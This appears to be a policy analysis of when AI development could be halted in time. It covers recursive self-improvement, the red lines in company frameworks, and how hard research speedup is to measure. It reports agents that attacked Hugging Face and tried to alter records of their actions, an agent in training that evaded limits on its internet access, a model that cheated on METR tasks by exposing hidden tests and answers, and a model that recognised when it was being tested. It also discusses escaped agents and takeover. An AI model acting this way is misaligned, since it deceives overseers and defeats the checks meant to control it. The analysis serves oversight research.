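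A loop below the threshold can still speed up research a great deal. Nine per cent is 0.6 of the gain required, so an extra unit of software progress would lead to another 0.6 of a unit, which would lead to 0.36, and so on. The total is

1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5

If the loop kept this strength and outside inputs grew as before, software progress would settle at roughly 2.5 times the pace it would have without AI help. At a strength of 0.8 it would settle at 5 times that pace, and at 0.9, 10 times. The speedup climbs steeply as the loop approaches the point where it sustains itself, so a halt triggered by observed danger could come too late even if the loop never reached that point.

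The 9 per cent could easily be too high, because it relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, which METR considers very weak evidence. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam puts the loop much further below the threshold and thinks it would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If his measure of strength works in the same way, the loop is at 0.1 to 0.2 and software progress would be only about 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast as without AI, a little below the constant 1.3x case in the table.

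Naam draws on OpenAI's records of the research tasks it gives its models. From January to July 2026, the longest tasks the models could finish without human help 80 per cent of the time were ones that would have taken a person about 15 minutes. The figure for July was about the same as the average for the whole period. This is good evidence that models were still far from doing research alone, and it suggests they were not quickly getting closer. It is weaker evidence about the speed of research, since a model that needs some help can still save its users a lot of time. Staff may also have given the models harder tasks as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress.

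METR's report, published two months later, makes Naam's lower estimates hard to reconcile with what has happened at Anthropic. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam had also argued that there was no sign yet of AI progress accelerating. METR has now found an acceleration, although its finding covers only tasks with clear right answers. Naam expects AI to become superhuman at those tasks, but he does not expect this to make it superhuman at everything else.

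### Why the loop could still slow down

A faster pace may also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues describe growth spurts, in which AI improves one part of model training much more than the others. Under Amdahl's law, if the other parts use half of a company's computing power, overall efficiency can at most double, and the spurt ends unless AI can improve those parts too.

Rising costs could have the same effect. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last, according to Noahpinion. Some people who work on AI similarly criticized METR's report, saying that Anthropic's progress seems to come from even faster growth in spending on computing power. METR says it is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. Both could be right, because companies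 also use chips to run experiments and AI agents. If the speedup does depend on that spending, it will end when companies can no longer afford to increase it.

Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen if these limits did not apply. Their tenfold increase in the pace of progress begins once AI does all AI research, which it does not yet do. They assume that software efficiency first doubles in about 4.5 months, and that each later doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. On these figures, the pace would double after about nine and a half months, again a little under five months later, and a third time about two and a half months after that. Each time the pace doubles, a reactive halt has half as long to take effect.

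The calculation depends on *r*, the returns to research effort, staying above 1. For two of the three subfields that Chan and colleagues cite, the 90 per cent range of estimates includes values below 1, and one range runs from 0.38 to 2.7. They also warn that the estimates may be too high. Computing power grew quickly over the period the data cover, and it may have produced some of the gains that appear to come from better ideas.

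The time it takes to go once around the loop also limits how fast AI can improve. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this the generation time in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He shows that progress cannot shoot up towards infinity unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero, though it can still grow faster than exponentially. If each generation takes three months, at most one new generation could arrive during a five-week lag before a halt, but if each takes a week, five could. A waiting period would keep the generation time long, and its critics tend to overlook that this would make a reactive halt more likely to come in time, provided companies did not get around the waiting period by overlapping their projects.

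AI could also improve at research suddenly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and have now produced a proof of one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. He thinks AI research resembles this kind of mathematics, because it has many fairly easy discoveries left for anyone persistent enough to find them. If he is right, the speedup might jump from 2x to 6x with one new model, leaving no chance to react at 3x or 4x. A three-month lag would then allow 18 months of progress.

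The evidence supports a speedup between the table's extremes. A constant 1.3x now looks too low for Anthropic, and nobody has shown that the speedup will reach 9x within fifteen months. A rise from about 2x to 3x or 4x over the next year seems quite possible, even if the loop remains too weak to sustain itself. In that case, a reactive halt could come in time if it took weeks, but would let through about a year of progress if it took three or four months.

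### How long people took to react in 2026

Several events in 2026 give an idea of how long real delays last. The last column of the table shows how much ordinary progress would fit into each delay if research went twice as fast.

| Event | Response | Delay | Progress at 2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | OpenAI identifies its agents, 20 July | 9 days | 18 days |
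| The same attack | OpenAI announces a pause in part of its training, 18 August | 38 days | 2.5 months |
| An agent in training gets around limits on its internet access, 20 September | OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models, by 25 September | 5 days or less | 10 days or less |
| Access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, 18 June | The Australian government receives a report, 10 September | 84 days | 5.5 months |
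| Anthropic's models plausibly pass an early-warning threshold for automated research, by 15 July | METR publishes that conclusion, 5 November | 113 days | 7.4 months |

In the Hugging Face case, the victim disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI then acted at once to contain them, but took another four weeks to announce the training pause, which Axios reported would last two weeks. The company may have begun the pause before announcing it, so the lag could be shorter than 38 days.

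The September response was quicker and broader. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the training run involved, then paused all other training, testing and use that let its most capable models operate tools. The Associated Press instead connected the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. By that account, the pause came weeks or months after the incidents.

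The Medicare case took much longer than either. A government that learns of an incident after 84 days cannot order a halt any sooner, so a reactive halt that governments control needs a reporting deadline. Companies can also be slow to find or disclose incidents in their own tests. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April.

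The last row of the table, on a research trigger, shows that a pre-emptive halt can have a long lag too. Anthropic's August risk report assessed the models the company had on 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already passed the company's early-warning threshold.

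A few days before METR's reports came out, Anthropic told potential investors that it might "imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration caused by AI, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, which Dean Ball wrote after joining OpenAI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already met it. A halt triggered by this threshold could therefore have begun in July or still not have begun by November, depending on who judged the evidence. In the illustrative example, a four-month delay at the start allows about nine months of progress, compared with 6.7 months for a three-month lag.

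### What the pauses show

People who want to wait for evidence of danger can point out that OpenAI did stop, even though no law required it to and the harm was small. It responded faster to the second incident than to the first, as one would expect if it had learned from experience. If research is going twice as fast and a company can pause within five weeks of an incident, about two and a half months of ordinary progress happen before the pause, which is less than the gap between many model releases. The pauses also stopped research with the models that had misbehaved, so they addressed the danger directly.

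But these pauses covered one company, and the August pause covered only part of its training. An industry-wide halt would need either an agreement between competitors or a government order, and nobody has yet shown how long either would take. Chan and colleagues argue that normal policymaking would be too slow during an intelligence explosion, so governments should prepare responses and activate them when the evidence arrives. If harm occurred at month 12 and an unprepared government took a year to pass a law, companies in the illustrative example would make more than 200 months of progress at the ordinary pace before the halt. The example is unreliable that far ahead because it implies a speedup of almost 30x, but even at a constant 2x, the total would be four years.

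The warnings were also mild by luck. The Hugging Face agents attacked a company that noticed them, and they tried to alter the records of what they had done. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, former US Treasury official Martin describes OpenAI as having effectively lost control of its technology. Agents better at hiding might have gone unnoticed for weeks or months longer.

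A halt might also be less useful once agents are more capable. Chan and colleagues worry that such agents could keep running on computers outside their developer's control and form networks that are hard to shut down. Halting the training of new models would not stop copies that had already escaped. According to Zvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. If the first serious harm were a takeover, a halt triggered by that harm would come too late.

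How much lag people can tolerate also depends on the danger. In hacking, AI can help defenders find and fix weaknesses about as quickly as it helps attackers exploit them, so defenders may keep up even when research is very fast. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one patient at a time. Those steps would not keep up with faster research, so a year of progress during the lag might do limited damage in hacking but much more in biology.

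## Where the line would be drawn

A halt can come too late because people react slowly or because the line that triggers it is drawn in the wrong place. Three leading developers have published lines for AI research automation. A group of scientists proposed one in 2024, and OpenAI suggested a different kind in November 2026.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out when the company will add protections or stop development, has two lines for "AI self-improvement", called High and Critical. Anthropic has a line in its responsible scaling policy, and Google DeepMind has two in its Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version). The scientists' rule comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. OpenAI's newer idea uses a score called perplexity, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how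 much smarter than people AI can get*.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, would replace OpenAI's Critical level with a limit on *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate.

| Line | Quantity | Value | Who decides | What follows | Exit clause |
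|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help that AI gives researchers | Like a very good mid-career engineer assisting each researcher, compared with 2024 | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal group | Tighter security | OpenAI may lower its protections if a rival goes ahead without comparable ones |
| OpenAI, Critical | Research ability, or time per model generation | A superhuman research agent, or one fifth of the 2024 time for several months | The same | Development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate protections | The same |
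| Anthropic | Pace of AI progress | A sustained 2x | Anthropic | Risk assessment and protections, with no promise to pause alone | The whole policy is voluntary |
| Google DeepMind | Pace of AI progress, or research ability | Substantially faster than historical rates, or able to replace any Google team that improves AI at similar cost | Google | Stronger security, and a safety review before wide use | What Google does may depend on whether other developers do the same |
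| Forethought's measured warning sign | Pace of software progress | Twice the 2020–23 pace, measured over up to 18 months (the danger threshold itself is three times) | The company, with outside approval to continue | A pause | Strong protections remove the need to pause |
| Scientists' rule, 2024 | Human approval | No AI copies or improves itself without it | Not stated | A ban | None |
| OpenAI's November proposal | Perplexity and other tests | Not set | Developers, by agreement | No further progress until safeguards are ready | Limits loosen as safety methods improve |
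| LessWrong essay | Time horizon at 50 per cent success | Two months | An independent body | A halt | None |

Among the developers' own lines, only OpenAI's Critical level calls for a halt to development.

### How fast is too fast

OpenAI's High level is an early line with a mild response. The company treats it as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to speed up, and wants to have made significant progress on safety and security by the time a model reaches it. The newsletter ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, judged that the level was not too high, since the self-improvement abilities of models below it were not frightening. OpenAI placed its GPT-6.2 Astra model at High in November 2026, according to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

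The Critical level describes AI that can carry out AI research with no human help. OpenAI would recognise it by either of two signs. The first, which should appear earlier, is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The second is a model that produces a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and can keep this up for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shorter time, which implies that the same progress took about twenty weeks in 2024.

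A line drawn at a fivefold speedup in AI research would be very hard to reach. Under Redwood Research's rough assumptions, and with no extra computing power for experiments, AI would have to make research staff about 34 times as fast to reach it, compared with 5.3 times for a twofold speedup. A company that bought more chips would need a smaller staff speedup. But if computing power does limit research, AI could become extremely capable without ever making a company's research five times as fast.

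The LessWrong critic argues that this sign would also appear too late. If "several months" means six, and the speedup rises from 1x to 5x and stays there, the critic calculates that companies would make roughly three years of progress before the halt began. Six months at 5x accounts for two and a half of those years. The rise itself would add the other six months if the speedup climbed steadily over two months. If the climb took a year, it would add three years, for a total of five and a half.

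Six months of the 30 would have happened without AI. The critic also expects the speedup to grow beyond 5x. The table shows how much ordinary progress fits into a six-month confirmation period, first with a constant speedup and then with the growth in the earlier illustrative example, where the speed that AI adds doubles every five months.

| Speedup at which the six months begin | Speedup stays constant | Speedup keeps growing |
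|---|---|---|
| 2x | 12 months of progress | 15 |
| 3x | 18 | 25 |
| 5x | 30 | 43 |

At four weeks per generation, six months would be enough for six new generations of models, the same number Häggström assumed between takeoff and the loss of control.

In explaining the Critical level, OpenAI also says it expects progress at that speed to reach the point where "our current oversight practices are insufficient", including for keeping control of the AI system. A halt that waited for several months of such progress would therefore begin after oversight had already failed.

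But the critic gives too little weight to OpenAI's promises to act earlier. The company says it will start work on protections when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, and that models it forecasts will reach Critical need extra protections during development. If OpenAI forecast well, it could act before the sign appeared. However, the framework leaves the forecasting to the company and does not describe how it would forecast a research speedup.

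AI progress would reach Anthropic's line, a sustained doubling of its pace, much earlier than OpenAI's. Google DeepMind does not set a number for its line on speed, though an earlier version of its framework gave twice the 2020–24 pace as an example.

Even where the numbers look similar, Forethought compares progress with 2020–23 and OpenAI compares it with 2024. If progress was already faster in 2024, the same pace would be a smaller multiple under OpenAI's rule. Forethought also counts only software progress, while OpenAI counts the time needed for a new generation of models. So on Redwood Research's split of AI progress, Forethought's 2x warning sign corresponds to an overall speedup of about 1.7x. Any common rule would have to fix the comparison period and say which kind of progress counts.

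### Who judges, and when the rule gives way

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews test results and recommends what to do. Company leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI allows for outside testing where it thinks a model needs it.

Outside organisations tested the biology and hacking abilities of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, but the LessWrong critic found no outside evaluators of self-improvement in its safety report. Zvi's account of the report on GPT-6.2 also describes outside tests for biology and hacking, but names no outside evaluator for the five self-improvement tests it lists. In one of these, the model has to find out why a real OpenAI experiment failed, and in another it has to cut the training time of a small language model. Zvi thinks these tests are good enough when combined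 with the experience of staff who use the model, but only the company has access to that experience.

The critic also objects that OpenAI's framework does not explain what counts as a generational improvement, how to tell whether two improvements are equivalent, or how many months "several" means. To show how uncertain such measurements are, the critic cites Epoch AI's estimate of how fast training methods improve, which ranges from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The top of that range is about three times the bottom, so uncertainty of this size could hide a 2x acceleration more easily than a 5x one. The objection about undefined terms is stronger, because it would remain even if the measurements were perfect.

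The exit clause applies if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable protections. OpenAI may then lower the protections it requires of itself, but only if it meets several conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done.
- It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.
- It must announce the change publicly.
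- It must remain more protective than the rival, and share information to prove it.

The critic calls this clause an escape hatch. It does not cancel the Critical level, and its conditions would prevent OpenAI from simply copying its least careful rival. But a halt at Critical lasts only until OpenAI has specified protections that meet its own standard, so lowering the standard would end the halt sooner. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether it met most of the conditions, and being more protective than a rival would mean little if that rival had almost no protections.

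OpenAI can also change the lines. The April 2025 version of the framework gave self-improvement its own category, partly because a rapid acceleration would be hard to track. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped treating mass persuasion as one of the framework's dangers (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*).

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. On 18 August it announced a rewrite because the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that the company's Astra model might have reached Critical in hacking. In November, OpenAI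 was still grading new models as High or Critical.

Under the April 2025 wording, OpenAI halts development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate protections. It paused some work on Astra in August, but by November it had released two models that it placed at Critical for hacking, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, with what it described as its strongest safeguards yet. A conditional halt is supposed to end this way, and the example suggests that a halt at Critical for self-improvement might last only weeks or months, unless the rewritten framework makes the standard for resuming much harder to meet.

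### Lines that do not depend on speed

A line based on what a model can do avoids the need to estimate how fast research would have gone without it. OpenAI draws a line of this kind at a superhuman research agent but names no test for it. The critic adds that once a model is better than the best human researchers, there would be too little time left to act. Google DeepMind's second line is somewhat earlier and more specific, because a model would only have to match the company's research teams at a similar cost.

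The critic would instead halt development when METR finds that a model succeeds 50 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person two months. The critic chose two months because a good researcher working without AI might need about that long to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, would accept. The critic admits that the figure is somewhat arbitrary and perhaps too permissive. The main aim is for companies to commit in advance to a concrete threshold and for an independent body to decide when a model has crossed it.

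The critic hoped this would leave about two years to prepare, if time horizons kept doubling about every three and a half months. The estimate depends on the starting point and on how one counts two months. If two months means full-time work, or about 350 hours, a model with a 16-hour horizon would need about four and a half doublings to get there, which would take roughly 16 months.

METR already publishes time horizons for many companies' models, which is a practical advantage of the proposal. However, METR said in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks. Before the line could work, somebody would have to build much longer tasks and find out how long people take to do them.

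A two-month horizon is also a less cautious line than it sounds, because a model that succeeds half the time can try again, and a company can run thousands of copies at once. By the time one model could produce a conference paper this way, AI would probably be doing most of the work of running experiments, and the remaining limits would be computing power and the choice of what to study. The line still comes before a superhuman researcher, so it would leave more time than the first of OpenAI's two Critical signs.

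In the version that Field and colleagues put to some of the researchers they interviewed, the rule scientists proposed in 2024 would bar AI systems from copying or improving themselves unless people had explicitly approved and helped. The rule does not require measuring what the systems can do. A company could check whether it was following the rule by looking at who had authorised each training run.

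The rule is weak because the word "improve" is vague. AI systems already write code that goes into their successors, and one researcher pointed out that even an automatic program that makes other software run faster involves some intelligence. Read strictly, the rule could forbid ordinary programming tools, but a loose reading would let an AI system design its entire successor as long as a person approved the plan and helped a little. The requirement for assistance rules out full recursive self-improvement, but a person can approve work without understanding it. The rule would therefore do little to slow research, though it would make somebody responsible for each step.

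### Perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a line based on how well models predict text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage, and it falls when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

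Pachocki reports the logarithm of this score. kv.by's *OpenAI призывает индустрию к единым стандартам оценки и контроля ИИ* gives the figure as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was choosing among the equivalent of 2.7 tokens and GPT-4 among 2.5. New abilities in mathematics and hacking appeared once the figure fell below 0.8, or about 2.2 tokens. Nobody could have predicted the score at which they would emerge. Pachocki expects the next transformative change between 0.68 and 0.70, which is almost exactly 2 tokens.

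His case for a limit rests on this unpredictability. If developers know that lower perplexity brings new abilities but not which ones, they can stop at an agreed score until they can better monitor what comes next. He also thinks AI could help make fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, and that these could outpace progress in monitoring. A perplexity limit would apply in the same way whether people or AI systems had done the research, so no one would need to work out how much AI had contributed.

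Perplexity doesn't capture much of the progress that comes from reasoning. Companies first train a model to predict text, then train it further to work through problems step by step before answering. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki accepts that this reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Two models could therefore have the same score even if one was much better at AI research. A limit on perplexity alone would also encourage companies to focus on reasoning, which it would not restrict. Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measurements, but those would have to capture the gains from reasoning.

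He also notes that developers test on different texts, so their scores are hard to compare, and that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, since some text is inherently unpredictable. Pachocki expects that as models approach that minimum, smaller improvements in the score will bring larger jumps in intelligence. Limits set at equal score intervals would then allow larger and larger jumps.

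PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief said companies' perplexity scores are not directly comparable, and that researchers at Google DeepMind noted that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. Diario TI adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures because they come from the company's internal code. Having an independent body test all companies' models on the same secret passages would solve part of the problem, but companies would have to give that body access to their models before release.

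The proposal also sets neither a limit nor a date, though the range that Pachocki expects to be transformative suggests putting the first limit somewhere above 0.70. Pachocki gave an example of the progress he wants first, a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

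Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea in an essay. They argue that humans could lose control of even an AI system with perfectly good values if it became too much more intelligent than the people overseeing it. They want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and they want developers to show they have enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin notes that they do not explain where the first threshold would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

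Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure, according to Diario TI. But he wants the law to set the limits, while Altman and Brockman rely on agreement between developers. None of the three proposes a halt now.

### The choice between early and late

If the line is set at a small speedup, a measurement error could easily make a company appear to have crossed it. METR's range for the recent acceleration at Anthropic ran from 1.3x to 3x, so a company that measured a 2x speedup might have a much smaller one. If the rule required a full halt, the company would lose months of work and its rivals would gain from the error. People would also be less likely to believe the next alarm. A 5x speedup is easier to identify, but the earlier table shows how much progress a company could make while confirming it.

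One way to ease this choice is to require milder responses at earlier lines and a halt only at later ones. OpenAI already does this in part, requiring tighter security at High and a halt at Critical. Its August announcement added another intermediate response. According to Constantin, OpenAI now monitors every token its most capable models produce during reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. This uses about 20 per cent more computing power. If a line at 2x required something similar, a false alarm would mean using about a fifth more computing power for some training runs, a much smaller burden than stopping.

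A mild response at 2x does not remove the need for a halt later. OpenAI leaves a wide gap between its High level and the level that requires a halt. A company could pass High, reach three or four times its 2024 pace of research, and still not have to stop. A line at 3x, or at a two-month time horizon, would fill part of that gap.

### What AI researchers would accept as a line

Field and colleagues asked 25 interviewees which milestones would signal a rapid acceleration, and which red lines should trigger a major response from developers or governments. Twenty named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but they did not agree on what would show that it had arrived.

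The most common suggestion for where to draw the line was coding ability, which came up in eight interviews. One professor would take notice if a model could write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake. Five people wanted a demonstration, such as an AI system training another model by itself, even if it could not do so reliably. Others suggested a tenfold increase in researchers' productivity, a 40-hour time horizon, or the point when people can no longer understand how a model works. Another suggestion was a company's decision to keep its best models for its own use, since rivals would then learn less about them.

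Several of these suggested lines would be reached long before the danger and others close to it, so people who share the worry could start a halt at very different times. A 40-hour horizon, for example, comes about three doublings before the LessWrong critic's two-month horizon.

The researchers also disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems. A forecasting researcher described the main one, that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk it represents. Perplexity, for example, is easy to state as a number but is weak evidence of whether a model can take over AI research. The 2024 rule on human approval describes the danger well, but people can disagree over what counts as improvement.

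One researcher warned that red lines set early could hold back useful work, while those set late are "useless when you actually need them". Another thought AI might pass a fixed threshold and it would turn out to be "not that big of a deal". A former employee of a frontier company described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", because a simple rule is crude but hard to argue with. That is a good reason to keep the rule simple even if it fits the danger imperfectly. OpenAI's Critical level would have less of this advantage, because the company interprets almost every term in it.

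These interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and the 25 who agreed were not a random sample. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before AI agents broke into Hugging Face and before METR reported the acceleration at Anthropic, so some participants may have changed their minds.

Almost all of them favoured greater transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds. They wanted companies to report how far they had automated their research, and outsiders to see more of how companies use their models internally. OpenAI has since asked Congress for something similar, including shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. Reporting alone would not stop development, but if every frontier company had to report the same figures, a government could use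 evidence from the whole industry to choose a line. It would also have a record of each company's pace before AI began to speed it up.

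## Can research speedup be measured well enough to stop on?

Companies can measure how fast their AI models are improving, with some difficulty, but measuring research speedup also requires knowing how fast the models would improve without AI help. Nobody can observe that, because no frontier company still works without AI. Anthropic accepts that public benchmarks show what AI models can do but not how much they speed up AI development, and that evidence of the speedup has to come from inside the companies.

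People infer research speedup from related measures, such as the length of the tasks a model can finish, the amount of code it writes or the rise in its test scores. Each can be wrong by chance, and a company that would have to stop may be able to influence the result.

### Time horizons

METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a time horizon can depend on one scoring decision. METR (2026) reported in June that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its interim submissions that would reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the horizon in two other ways.

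| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon at 50 per cent success | 95 per cent range | Share of a two-month line |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | A thirtieth |
| Discards the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | A fifth |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Over four fifths |

The last column refers to the proposal to halt development at a horizon of two months, or about 333 hours at 2,000 working hours a year. If horizons double every three and a half months, OpenAI's models would reach that threshold in about 17 months, eight months or one month, depending on the row. The range in the middle row runs from less than two days of work to more than five years, so METR could not have said whether the model had already passed it.

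METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. Based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, it still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical level. That was a reasonable judgement, but a rule that depended on the horizon would have had no robust number to use.

Estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. METR used to estimate that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold each year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in 2026, and then estimated much faster recent progress. It had already suspected that progress sped up in 2024, but had only six data points to support this.

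The best models may now be much closer to the two-month line than METR's standard figure for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes METR's review of an early version of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Anthropic told METR that the model solves "a clear majority" of a set of research tasks that represent about a month of unpublished academic work. If each task represents a month of work and the tasks resemble METR's own, the model is less than one doubling from the line. But Anthropic chose the tasks, and outsiders cannot see them.

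A company can also influence the result. METR thinks that the instructions given to a model and the wording of a task affect how often it cheats. A company could give evaluators a weaker model than its own staff use, though this is less of a concern for GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI gave METR both the final model and a version with fewer restrictions.

### Code, task shares and staff estimates

The most dramatic figures often come from companies describing their own work. Anthropic's engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did a few years ago, according to Stokel-Walker. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used a similar figure to estimate that coding agents alone had more than doubled how much each researcher gets done. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

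A simple model shows why eight times the code can mean only about twice the research. Suppose that research output depends on code and on everything else, and that code counts for a third:

research output ≈ code^(1/3) × other work^(2/3)

If code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, output doubles. But Kwa assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as it was before 2025. If AI takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the effective increase in code is fourfold and output rises by only about 1.6x. Even if each researcher really did get twice as much done, research would speed up by only about 1.3x under Redwood Research's formula.

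Readers of Kwa's note raised a further problem. One wrote that his team can now test more product ideas, but finds good ones about as often as before. Code now takes little effort to write, so people use it for things that were not worth doing earlier. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that by mid-2026 GitHub, a site where programmers store their work, was handling 275 million saved changes a week. A company could raise its own total without dishonesty just by letting its agents write longer programs.

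Anthropic's index of research automation comes closer to providing the information needed to decide on a halt. It estimates the share of the company's AI research that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes the work with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. If those tasks had taken 26 per cent of staff time and now took none, while everything else stayed the same, the company's work would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with the other 74 per cent. It could be smaller if Claude mostly leads work that nobody would otherwise have done.

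Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the index depends on how those models rate projects as well as on the company's definition of "leading". A newer model might rate the same project differently. Outsiders could easily check the ratings by rating a random sample of projects themselves, but the company would still have chosen which projects the index covers.

OpenAI made a similar claim in *Research acceleration*. It said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. By Naam's reading of OpenAI's data, the models could finish only 15-minute tasks without help at least 80 per cent of the time. Both can be true because the intern has a person directing it, while Naam counts only tasks that the models finish alone. A halt triggered by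 OpenAI's claim would begin much earlier than one triggered by Naam's figure.

OpenAI uses five tests of self-improvement, not the intern claim, to decide whether a model has reached its High level. The tests include writing faster programs for its chips, improving an already trained model within a fixed budget and competing on past machine learning contests. In November, OpenAI decided that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol had not, although Zvi points out that the two scored almost the same on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. He also reports that Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than its predecessor did. If a model does worse in tests than in real work, OpenAI could underestimate its ability.

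Asking staff gives the highest estimates. In October, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that the figures came from informal polls that people answered with little effort. Under Redwood Research's formula, a true 12x productivity gain would speed up research by almost 3x. METR's best guess is that AI has sped Anthropic up by about 1.7x, which would require staff to be only about 3.7 times as fast.

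Survey estimates of AI's effect on work are also open to doubt. When METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work, they estimated 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that people had overestimated their gains in the past. In a separate review, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

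### Trials with a control group

METR's staff had good reason to be cautious. In 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. They took 19 per cent longer with it, but afterwards still believed it had saved them 20 per cent. Readers cited this result in *Wunan's Shortform* when discussing an Anthropic model report in which heavy users estimated a median gain of 2x.

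AI models have improved so much since then that the 19 per cent figure no longer applies. But the trial is still the best evidence that people cannot reliably judge how much AI speeds them up, even right after doing the work.

METR collected new data for a follow-up, which its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists among its work on measuring the acceleration of AI research. By then, many programmers did not want to work without AI, and some withheld the tasks on which they expected it to help most. The comparison therefore left out the work where the gains were probably largest, and METR decided to change the experiment's design.

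This problem will get worse as AI becomes more useful. A company could avoid it by randomly assigning which model each employee uses, instead of whether they use AI at all. It could then measure how much the newest model adds by comparing how quickly staff finish similar projects with that model and with the previous one. The company could run this test if it adopted Forethought's proposal to let a few employees try a new model before everyone else.

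Even a perfect trial would measure only uplift, and someone would still have to estimate how that uplift affects the whole company. A company could also choose tasks that favor the result it wants. Trials are more useful for checking other measures, especially surveys, than as a trigger for halting.

### Capability scores over time

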